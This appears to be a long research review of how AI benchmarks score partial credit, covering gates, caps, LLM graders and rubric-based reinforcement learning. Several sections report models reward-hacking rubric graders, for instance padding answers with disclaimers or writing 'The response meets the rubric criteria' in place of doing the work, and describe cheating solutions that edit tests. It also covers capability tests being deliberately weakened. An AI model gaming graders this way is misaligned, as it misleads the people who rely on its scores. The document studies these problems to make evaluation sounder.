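Some tasks have further controls. For 35 tasks, the grader must accept a valid solution that differs from the reference. For 30, it must reject a solution that cheats, for example by editing the tests, recognising the grader's specific inputs or switching off the feature under test. For 42, it must give a lazy solution a low score.

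Some conditions have to be gates because untouched code must fail each weighted criterion. For example, "The project's existing tests still pass" is already true before the agent starts work, so weighting it would give points to an agent that did nothing. It has to be a gate, which can only take points away.

These controls are a good model for other benchmarks, but their coverage is limited. A reference solution that scores 1.00 shows only that the grader accepts the answer its author had in mind. Alternative solutions test whether it accepts other correct answers, but 65 of the 100 tasks have none. Seventy tasks have no cheating solution. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders, which would also help because Toptal is currently checking its own work.

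None of the three required tests checks whether partial credit is accurate, since the right score in each is either 0 or 1. To check this, Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) had people make presentations at four levels of completion for *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark of PowerPoint editing tasks. A presentation with no progress should score 0, one with some progress should score below 0.5, one with significant progress should score at least 0.5 but below 1, and a perfect one should score 1.

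On 30 sampled tasks, the rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with human judgements of these levels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then fixed the faults the test exposed, so the final rubrics are probably better. However, the people who made the test presentations also helped write the rubrics, and may have overlooked the same kinds of partial solution in both.

### Arbitrary weights and thresholds

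A common objection to graded scores is that someone has to invent the weights. Evaluators can make the weights a little less arbitrary. In TheAgentCompany, for example, someone who hadn't created the task checked whether each checkpoint's points matched its importance. But two careful people can still disagree about whether a criterion deserves 10% or 20%.

Caps can make a rule less sensitive to such choices. *UniClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, gives 30% of the weight in one rubric to completing the task correctly and the rest to things like evidence and thorough searching. Without a cap, a well-documented submission with the wrong result could score up to 70%. Under the rubric, graders may adjust the weights, but the caps still apply.

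The thresholds then become the arbitrary part. *AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of AI agents by combining a weighted score with gates for basics, safety and demonstrated behaviour. The safety gate limited the rating of 20 of the software repositories it assessed, while the weighted score limited only one. Its developers acknowledge that they set the gate thresholds by judgement and that these matter more than the weights. Evaluators' time is therefore probably better spent on choosing the thresholds than on debating the weights.

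Publishing the verdict on each criterion, gate and cap lets readers apply their own scoring rule. If moving the cap from 0.60 to 0.50 changes the ranking, readers should treat the systems that swap places as tied.

### When one verdict decides the score

A cliff, or sharp drop in the scoring rule, magnifies grading errors. In the example with ten equal criteria and a cap of 0.60, one grading mistake on a flawless attempt lowers the score by 0.10 if it concerns an ordinary criterion, 0.40 if it concerns the essential one, and 1.00 if it concerns a gate.

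Errors also accumulate as evaluators add gates. If a grader wrongly fails each gate 2% of the time, independently, almost 10% of flawless attempts at a task with five gates will score 0. Evaluators should therefore use few gates and base them on checks that a program can make reliably. ExpertCrowd-SWE does this fairly well. Only 14 tasks have gates, and language models decide less than 1% of the total weight.

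Sharp cutoffs don't always make a ranking less stable, though. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, gives partial credit but sets the score to 0 if an agent fails a mandatory requirement. On its conversational tasks, Anthropic's Opus had the highest full-credit rate under both of the language models used as graders. Changing the grader moved the lead in average graded score from Opus to Google's Gemini. The difference was only 0.005, and neither measure separated the models conclusively.

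Gates can also erase real progress. In the rule that Gandhi and colleagues call gate-then-average, a rubric has critical and non-critical items. If any critical item scores 0, so does the branch of the rubric that contains it, and otherwise the score depends on the non-critical items. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, scores its tasks this way. Gandhi and colleagues found that the rule often gave 0 to useful partial work, such as adding the right shape to a slide but putting it in the wrong place. They use a different formula:

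s = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

where C is the average score on the critical items and N is the average on the others. An attempt that earns half of each scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. The non-critical items can only lower the score, by at most 0.3, so an agent can't collect points from them while ignoring the main task. However, the critical items can still make up for each other. An attempt that meets nine out of ten can score 0.9, even if the one it misses makes the result unusable.

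### Valid work that fails a gate

A gate is easiest to justify when failing it makes the rest of the work worthless. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, includes a task in which the agent programs a cutting machine. The grader gives no credit for the shape of the finished part unless a simulation shows that the tool won't collide with anything or gouge the material. Without that gate, a program that would wreck the part could score well for coming close to the right shape.

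Other gates deny credit for inactivity. *Anchor* (2026) describes tasks in which an agent must repair a broken plan or decide which orders to accept. Leaving everything unchanged satisfies some of the checks, so the grader gives 0 to an agent that leaves the broken plan in place or changes none of the relevant records. But an agent can get past the gate on records by changing a single record, so the remaining criteria still have to test whether the change was right.

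The worst gates reject good work for reasons that have little to do with its quality. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the gates in 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam into three kinds. Critical gates protect the result, process gates enforce a method, and administrative gates check packaging, such as whether a file contains a required field. A correct answer would score 0 on an administrative gate if its file were incomplete, or on a process gate if it were obtained with the wrong program.

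The researchers then looked for runs that had failed only because of such a check. Their procedure could upgrade a run if its output values matched the reference answer and the agent hadn't falsely claimed success. Across five models and the 97 tasks they could regrade, it upgraded no runs, because every candidate also had the wrong values. This is some evidence that badly chosen gates weren't lowering scores on this benchmark. But the procedure compared values with a single reference, so it would have missed a valid solution with different values.

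One result in ExpertCrowd-SWE deserves that kind of check. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a software library, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored 0 on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues present this as the clearest example of gates catching behaviour that ordinary tests would reward. They may be right, but a gate that rejects a legitimate design would produce the same scores. Repeating the runs won't reveal the mistake if two models choose that design every time and the third doesn't.

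Someone has to read the rejected solutions to tell the difference. Only 80 runs in the whole benchmark failed a gate, so an independent engineer could review all of them. Evaluators can also prevent some disputes by stating each gate in the task, as ExpertCrowd-SWE does with its rule against modifying existing tests. When a gate is unstated, an agent that fails it may only have made a different reasonable choice rather than missed a requirement.

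## Graders, and models trained against a rubric

Partial credit gives graders more decisions to get wrong. Suppose one of the ten planted errors is a loop that stops one item too early, and a system reports only that the loop "may mishandle some inputs". A pass-fail grader often doesn't have to judge this report, because the attempt fails anyway if it misses any other error. A grader giving partial credit has to decide how much the report is worth, and could defend giving it no marks, half a mark or a full mark.

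### Scales and yes-or-no lists

A grader can mark the whole answer on a scale, such as 0 to 10, or check it against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On a scale, the difference between a 6 and a 7 is undefined unless the evaluator describes each level. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes yes-or-no lists as easy to combine but coarse, and scales with described levels as a middle ground. A list splits one large judgement into many small ones, but the grader still has to decide whether a vague statement meets a criterion.

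Errors on separate criteria partly cancel, but only if the grader errs in both directions. Let a be the chance that the grader credits a criterion the answer doesn't meet, and b the chance that it refuses one the answer does meet. If an answer meets a share p of the criteria, its expected score is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a grader credits 20% of unmet criteria (a = 0.2) and rejects 5% of met ones (b = 0.05), an answer that meets 30% of the criteria scores about 0.43 and one that meets 90% scores about 0.88. The poor answer gains far more from the grader's leniency, and a true gap of 0.60 shrinks to 0.45. Adding more criteria doesn't restore the gap, because this error is a bias and doesn't average out.

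The same grader distorts a pass-fail score differently. If there are ten criteria and the grader's errors are independent, an answer that meets three would pass about once in 90,000 attempts, but a flawless answer would fail 40% of the time. The main problem for pass-fail scores is therefore strict mistakes, rather than the lenient ones that mainly distort graded scores.

### One sentence about partial credit

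*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which language models marked a computer-vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people had already marked each exam independently, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The average difference ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points depending on the pair of graders.

The best model's marks were 1.64 points from the average of the two human marks. The researchers note that comparing this with the 2.61-point gap between the two humans favors the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels part of their errors. If those errors are independent and normally distributed, an equally accurate third grader would be about 2.26 points from the average, which is the fairer target. Six model configurations matched or beat 2.61, but only three were better than a human grader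 in a paired test that corrected for this advantage.

The researchers then put three sentences at the start of the grading instructions. The first told the model it was a harsh teaching assistant, the second told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and the third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

With these sentences, the average error rose to 8 points or more for 14 of the 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download). Three of them awarded almost no points, with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B averaging 0.00 out of 35 and GLM-4-9B averaging 0.56.

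Tests on three models showed that the policies, rather than the harsh tone, caused the grading failures. The first sentence, which set the tone, changed each model's error by less than two points when used alone. The sentence about partial credit, without the one about minimum scores, made Llama and Mistral stop grading. When the prompt called the assistant fair instead of harsh but kept both policies, Mistral's average error was still 25 points.

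The researchers leave the cause open. A likely one is that the new sentence contradicted the rest of the prompt, which divided each question's marks among its parts. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the submissions given 0 came with an explanation that itemised partial credit. But removing the breakdown of marks, which should have removed the conflict, made the grading worse in all five model families tested.

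Commercial models from three companies were less affected, though GPT-5.5's error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points. On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh instructions made ten of the 17 open-weight models worse at grading and seven better, because those seven had been too generous. An evaluator who had tested one of the seven only on the second exam might have concluded that the instructions improve grading.

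Training small models on about 3,900 exam answers with human marks largely fixed the problem. Five models graded both exams at least as well as a human grader, and harsh instructions then changed their errors by at most 0.32 points. Evaluators with fewer marked answers can still avoid the conflict. If a program that doesn't run should earn nothing, the grader can report whether it ran, and the scoring formula can give a zero if it didn't.

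### Testing a grader before using it

Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) required the grader in *MA-Bench* to pass a test before they used it. In the benchmark, models read a packet of documents about a fictional crisis and write the analysis that military planners start with. Experts wrote 1,257 yes-or-no criteria for ten scenarios. A single language model checks each analysis against the full list without seeing the packet, and gives no partial credit within a criterion.

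Four experienced planners graded a sample of 190 verdicts. A model could become the grader only if it passed two tests. Its agreement with the majority of the planners had to be at least as high as the planners' average agreement with each other, measured by kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 77% of verdicts and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is about 0.43. The model also needed an F1 of at least 0.80 at identifying failed criteria, so a grader that passed nearly everything couldn't qualify by agreeing on the easy cases. The chosen model had an F1 of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.54, compared with a kappa of 0.43 for the planners.

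This is better practice than reporting a single agreement rate, but the kappa comparison has the same flaw as the one with the exam graders. The majority verdict of four planners is less noisy than any one planner's, so a model can agree with it more closely than the planners agree with each other without being a better grader. Counting the model as a fifth planner was a fairer check, and it barely changed the group's overall kappa (from 0.42 to 0.41). An F1 of 0.82 on 190 verdicts is also too close to 0.80 to be a secure pass.

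The planners often disagreed with each other, even though Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues required every criterion to make a single claim that a grader could check in the text. Their kappa of 0.43 may be the more important number. The ranking of models was much more stable than the individual verdicts, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the original grader and one from another company. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of the criteria, and most models next to each other in the ranking scored too closely to separate.

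The grader's output format favours leniency because the grader lists only the criteria that an answer fails, and the rest pass. If the grader overlooks a missing requirement, the answer still gets credit for it.

An admission test also uses ordinary answers. A grader may judge those accurately but misjudge answers from a model that has learned, over thousands of attempts, what the grader accepts.

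### Training against a grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested what happens in that case. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions or about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a grader scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward for an answer was

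R = (Σ wᵢgᵢ over desirable criteria + Σ |wᵢ|(1 − gᵢ) over undesirable criteria) / Σ |wᵢ|

where gᵢ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion i describes the answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 5, 3 and −2. An answer that does only the first thing earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. An empty answer earns 0.2 for avoiding the fault, so the formula can have a trivial baseline above 0. The training rubrics had only positive weights, which reduces the reward to the weighted share of criteria met.

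The researchers ran the training with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they tested the model on the same 300 questions and picked out the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous test. They then measured how much of this new credit, by weight, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

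| Training grader and subject | Wrongly credited before training | Wrongly refused before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28% |

The two middle columns are shares of all verdicts on the untrained model's answers, judged against the panel's majority. They allow a rough estimate of the false credit to expect without gaming. In medicine, the panel credited the untrained model with about 25% of the rubric. GPT-OSS-120B would then have credited about 25 − 3.2 + 4.8 = 26.6%, of which 4.8 points, or 18%, was false. The rate during training was about the same, at 15–21%, so it may reflect the grader's ordinary mistakes more than anything the model learned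 to exploit. For GPT-4o-mini, the estimate is 36%, which is close to its rate at the start of training and far below the 65% it reached.

The 65% is a share of newly gained credit only, so it can rise because real progress slows. If a model first gains 61 true credits and 39 false ones, and later gains 21 true and 39 false, the rejected share rises from 39% to 65% with no increase in false credit. The researchers found that false credits also increased during training, so both effects probably contributed.

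The problem persisted in larger models. Versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained in medicine with the weak grader, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

#### Half of a compound criterion

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. One of the medical criteria asks an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. It can illustrate all the main kinds of error:

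- In 36% of cases the grader gave full credit for part of a compound criterion, as if an answer had mentioned the rise in plasma volume but not the comparison with red cells.
- In 35% it credited something the answer had left unsaid, as if it had inferred the dilution from a general remark about pregnancy.
- In 29% it accepted a related but different claim, or just the right topic, as if any discussion of blood changes would do.

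The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Better instructions may not help much with compound criteria, because the grading prompt already included an instruction to refuse credit unless the answer met every part. Splitting such criteria into their parts seems more promising, and an answer that meets half of the parts would then earn half the credit.

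### Higher scores for worse answers

A perfect grader can still reward bad answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the original model with those from the version trained on medical questions under the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

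The ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain much of this pattern. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. The answers' share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to any medical answer, improved most, from 26% to 60%.

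The graders who worked without the rubric still had instructions, which asked them to rate concision as one of five qualities and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. That ranking is sensible for medical advice, but it builds in some of the preference for the original model. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions.

Overall quality also fell less after training with the strong grader. In medicine, it fell 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone. In science, it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

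#### How far to trust the panel

These results come from small models, with a single training run for each combination of model, subject and grader. They also treat the panel's judgments as correct. The researchers checked the panel against medical and science experts on other answers, and its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on a version of F1 averaged over passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did. When the panel rejected credit that this grader had given, the panel may often have been wrong.

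The case against the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, is stronger. It scored 76.3 and 74.5 against the experts, and the false credit it gave grew steadily. The model trained with it was also tested on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that was not used in training. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed near it.

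### Dropping criteria at random

One remedy is to vary which rubric criteria count toward the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random selection of criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable.

Suppose answer A leads its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and answer B leads by 1 point on each of four. The full rubric treats them alike. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both still lead by 2 points on average, but A's lead vanishes half the time and B's only once in 16. In general, if d_k is an answer's lead on criterion k and f is the chance of dropping a criterion,

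average lead = (1 − f) × Σ d_k

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × Σ d_k²

A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns reward less reliably than a broad improvement does. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and measured progress with a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using rubrics that the models hadn't trained on. These are the stronger grader's scores for the model with 8 billion parameters:

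| Subject and reward | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the whole task.

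The evidence is stronger in science, where all six dropout runs, across three model sizes, beat the full rubric. In medicine, the gain could be noise. Only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped, had a second run. Its two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric.

Rubrics often contain near-copies of a criterion, and a trick that satisfies them keeps earning credit as long as one copy remains. If three copies each have an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together. They report higher scores in both subjects at all three model sizes, but the result for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine would have reversed if they had compared the first pair of runs instead of the second.

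The table also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to stop training at the peak. Even with the full rubric, the best science score was 10 points above dropout's later average. But the peak is hard to recognize during training, because the training grader's score keeps rising afterward.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that needs no stronger grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the model finds each answer with the rubric and without it:

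gap = average per token of [log P(answer given the question) − log P(answer given the question and the rubric)]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards 0 as the answers the model writes without seeing the rubric become more like those it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, the gap was closest to 0 within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The gap can't reveal faults in the rubric itself, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric, even if the rubric is bad.

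### Repairing the rubric with bad answers

Dropout leaves the rubric's omissions in place. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for these omissions before training begins. One language model tries to write an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. The grader confirms the full marks, and another model confirms the defect. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

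In one of their examples, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the rubric is repaired to check the continent too.

To test the rubrics, the researchers used pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77.1% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. Longer rubrics don't explain the improvement, since the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tests.

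The researchers then trained three small models against the repaired rubrics. These models came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with models trained on other rubrics, and they led on every measure that corrected for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less gaming, which seems right because they didn't measure false credit during training.

The attack also misses partial-credit gains, because it succeeds only if a bad answer earns full marks. A model in training is rewarded for any easy gain, such as adding a disclaimer that raises a mediocre answer from 0.4 to 0.5. An attacker could search for these gains by starting from a mediocre answer and trying to raise its score without improving it.

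The method relies on language models to recognise defects, so it can miss faults that the models share. In the ImpossibleRubrics tests, for example, graders disagreed widely about which answers went beyond the evidence.

### Answers that praise themselves

Some models learn to tell the grader that they have done the work. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained small models to imitate answers that a larger model had written while it could see the rubric. They then trained the small models on rubric scores from another model, Qwen3-32B. On a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the trained model described the steps without carrying them out, added "The response meets the rubric criteria," and received full marks. A model trained differently wrote out the formulas and got 0.648.

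By step 600 on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for claims like this. The researchers told the same grader to mark the flagged answers again and give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57.

This check is useful and takes an evaluator little effort, but the researchers ran it after training. A model trained against the stricter grader might have found another trick. In a separate run, the researchers left out the instruction telling the larger model to maximise its rubric score. The small model then learned to write outlines that earned credit for content they didn't contain.

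The remedy they did test in training was a different first stage. The small model writes its own answers, and at each word the larger model, which can see the rubric, supplies its probabilities for the next word. The small model learns to match those probabilities instead of copying finished answers. After the same second stage, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889.

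The advantage was smaller in the main comparison, where GPT-4o-mini had to quote the passage that met each content criterion and the researchers checked that the quotation was in the answer. On the same science benchmark, the new first stage led by 0.735 to 0.682 for the 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.829 to 0.815 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Self-praise evidently didn't ruin every model that began by imitating answers. The check also confirms only that the answer contains the quoted passage, which can still be false.

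### When the rubric is hidden

Many evaluations keep their rubrics secret, which stops a model from learning the quirks of particular criteria. One of the medical training rubrics requires an answer to use each of two names for an elbow injury at least twice, and learning to do that doesn't help with a question about asthma.

General habits carry over to rubrics a model wasn't trained on. The medical model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* never trained on HealthBench's rubrics, but after training its answers there were 1.7 times as long and included more disclaimers, and its score rose from 0.212 to 0.308. On questions that had a clear winner both with and without HealthBench's rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model 68% of the time when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original 57% of the time when it didn't. Some of the gain in score therefore came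 from habits that rubrics tend to reward.

Overall quality ratings fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench's questions, compared with 1.02 on the questions from the training collection. The researchers link the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those can't explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the model hadn't trained on them and the graders who gave the ratings didn't see them. A likelier reason is that the answers to HealthBench's questions lengthened less.

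A model can also learn to please a particular grader, and this skill carries over to rubrics it hasn't seen. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the model trained on the full medical rubrics eventually scored 72% on a hidden rubric when GPT-4o-mini, its training grader, graded the answers, but about 28% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers. Hiding the criteria gives little protection if the evaluation uses the training grader or one that makes similar mistakes.

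Evaluators usually don't know which grader a developer used, but they can score each system's answers with two graders and compare the gaps. Early in that training, GPT-4o-mini scored answers 29 points higher than Sonnet did, and by the end it scored them 44 points higher. If two systems in an evaluation showed those gaps, the extra 15 points would be a reason to read the answers from the system with the larger gap closely. A grader that was equally lenient to both systems wouldn't produce that difference, but a difference in writing style might.

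Two graders who apply the same rubric will both miss whatever it leaves out. To find gaming that exploits these gaps, evaluators need some judgements made without the rubric, preferably by people who know the subject. A sample of a few hundred answers should be enough to detect a disagreement as large as the one in the medical experiment.

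## Choosing a score for a safety decision

Evaluators can't prevent all gaming, so they have to decide how much of it to risk in return for a more informative score. A score with more levels carries more information about ability as long as systems behave the same way whatever the scoring rule. Once someone has an incentive to change the score, behaviour shifts towards whatever changes it with the least effort. The value of partial credit therefore depends on how strong that incentive is and how little effort is needed.

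The claim about information is true of individual scores but not of averages, which hid the difference between systems A and B.

Some of the pressure on scores comes from ordinary training. In a post on the limits of time-horizon measurements, a METR researcher points out that anything a program can grade can also become a training task. Developers train heavily on such tasks, so a test will tend to overestimate performance on real work unless it is more realistic than their training. This applies to pass-fail tests too, but the pressure does little harm if the easiest way to earn points is to do the work.

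### How much gaming cancels the advantage

If gaming raises every system's score by the same amount, it can push a system over a fixed threshold, but it doesn't affect comparisons between systems. Comparisons suffer when some systems gain more than others. Take systems C and D from the earlier example, which meet 50% and 70% of the criteria on a 50-task test. Suppose that gaming changes the gap between them by an unpredictable amount with standard deviation τ. The gap is then worth

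0.2 / √(SE² + τ²)

standard errors, where SE is the standard error without gaming. The last column of the table gives the τ at which the graded score separates C from D no better than a pass-fail score that nobody has gamed.

| Correlation between criteria | Gap in standard errors without gaming, graded and pass-fail | τ that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 and 1.1 | 17 points |
| 0.2 | 3.9 and 2.2 | 8 points |
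| 0.5 | 2.8 and 2.4 | 5 points |
| 1 | 2.1 and 2.1 | 0 points |

Partial credit can keep its advantage despite a lot of gaming if the rubric's criteria are independent. In most real rubrics the criteria are correlated, and a distortion of 5 to 8 points is enough to cancel that advantage. Training can produce a distortion that large. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the gap between a lenient grader's scores and a stricter one's grew by 15 points as the model trained.

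### Loose pass-fail tests

The table makes pass-fail scores look better than they are because it assumes that nobody games them. CAISI found successful cheating on three pass-fail benchmarks, and when a pass-fail test has one weak check, exploiting it earns the full score.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes one that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the waypoints, a driving route passes. Suppose a stricter grader has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is that the route is for walking. A driving route that meets the other nine scores 0.9, or 0 if the walking criterion is a gate. With the gate, the graded score resists a trick that works on the loose pass-fail score.

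However, a pass-fail score built from the same ten checks would also give the driving route 0. The resistance to gaming comes from checking for walking and not letting other criteria make up for failing that check. An evaluator worried about gaming should therefore improve the checks before choosing between graded and pass-fail scoring.

### When the developer wants a low score

A developer usually wants a high score on a product benchmark, but may prefer a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, because a high one may mean a delayed release or expensive security. The easiest way to get a low score is to test the model badly, with poor tools, a short time limit or few attempts.

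Pass-fail scores are very sensitive to how well a model is tested. Suppose a model meets each of ten independent criteria 95% of the time when tested well and 80% of the time when tested badly. Its graded score falls from 0.95 to 0.80, while its full-credit rate falls from 60% to 11%. If it is tested badly in five attempts, it has a 57% chance of never earning full credit. A report of "no successes" would then be accurate, but the graded score would show how close the model came.

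How close is too close depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, restricting the model is worthwhile when

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger costs 49 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 2%.

In an example with invented numbers, one model in ten is dangerous. A dangerous model completes the test task in 20% of attempts, and a harmless one never does. If a model fails all ten attempts, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to 1.2%, and an evaluator using only the pass-fail result would clear it. The table shows how that probability changes when the evaluator also knows whether the model's graded score was high or low.

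| Pressure on the score | Share of dangerous and harmless models with high scores | Probability of danger after a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% and 20% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| To score high | 90% and 60% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| To score low | 30% and 5% | 6.7% | 0.9% |

When there is no pressure to score high or low, a high graded score changes the safety decision. Pressure to score high makes high scores too common to be alarming, but low scores are still reassuring. Under pressure to score low, a low score means little, and a high score is more alarming than it would be without pressure because it goes against the developer's interest. Partial credit on a danger test is therefore most useful as evidence that a model may be dangerous, and should rarely be used to dismiss that concern.

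Bad testing also makes failed attempts less reassuring. If it cut a dangerous model's completion rate from 20% to 5%, ten failures would leave a 6% probability that the tested model is dangerous, before taking the graded score into account.

In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether AI systems can do serious harm on their own. Several of its rules make a low score harder to get by accident or on purpose. Testers should improve the model's tools and instructions until another team could no longer raise its performance quickly and predictably. The computing budget for a task should be at least twice what a person's labour on it would cost. If success rates don't approach 100% as tasks get easier, something may be wrong with the set-up. If the 95% confidence interval includes the danger threshold, testers must either run all the tasks again, with a correction for stopping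 early, or treat the model as above the threshold.

The protocol also limits the burden of false alarms. METR suggests very conservative thresholds because a developer whose model crosses one can often pause and build better tests before paying for expensive protections. METR acknowledges that the developer would then be under intense pressure to design the new tests to give the desired result.

### How METR's scoring changed

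#### Graded tasks and an even scale

In its 2023 call for graded test tasks, METR suggested building a web version of an obscure board game. A page with a vaguely functioning board would earn a little credit, and one that applied the rules correctly in every edge case would earn much more. METR asked for at least five sample results at different levels of ability, and for human testers to log their progress regularly so it could check whether the scores made sense. It also warned against yes-or-no tasks where an agent could guess the answer.

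The 2024 protocol aimed for a continuous and "evenly-spaced" measure of dangerous capability, so that developers could extrapolate it and see how much safety margin remained. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. If r₀ to r₆ are an agent's average success rates at the seven levels, its score is

L = r₀ + r₁ + … + r₆

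and its time horizon in hours is

H = 4ᴸ / 60

Raising the success rate by ten percentage points multiplies the horizon by 4⁰·¹, or about 1.15, whatever the starting rate. A point gained on tasks that take a few minutes raises the horizon as much as a point gained on tasks that take a month, although the short tasks offer a limited number of points.

A time horizon can hide the successes that matter most. One of METR's example agents completes 70% of day-long tasks but nothing longer, and has a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another completes 40% of day-long tasks, 30% of week-long ones and 20% of month-long ones, but has a horizon of 2.8 hours. METR's example of a month-long task is writing a worm and turning a network of computers into a botnet. Someone who wanted a botnet and could retry after failures would choose the agent with the shorter horizon.

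#### Back to pass or fail

For their 2025 time-horizon measurements, Kwa and colleagues used thresholds based on human performance to turn every continuous score into a pass or a fail. On HCAST, a set of software tasks that supplied most of the longer problems, the threshold was the target score that human testers had been given. The measurements also used RE-Bench, a set of seven eight-hour machine-learning problems. The researchers then fitted

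P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a task takes a person and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The horizon h is the length at which the fitted probability is 50%.

The researchers also tried the fit with continuous scores, which raised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, from about one hour to nearly two. They think continuous scoring captures more from the eight-hour problems but overstates the horizon, because averaging 0.5 on a task is easier than matching a person half the time. An agent that always does half of an eight-hour task would get an eight-hour horizon without finishing one.

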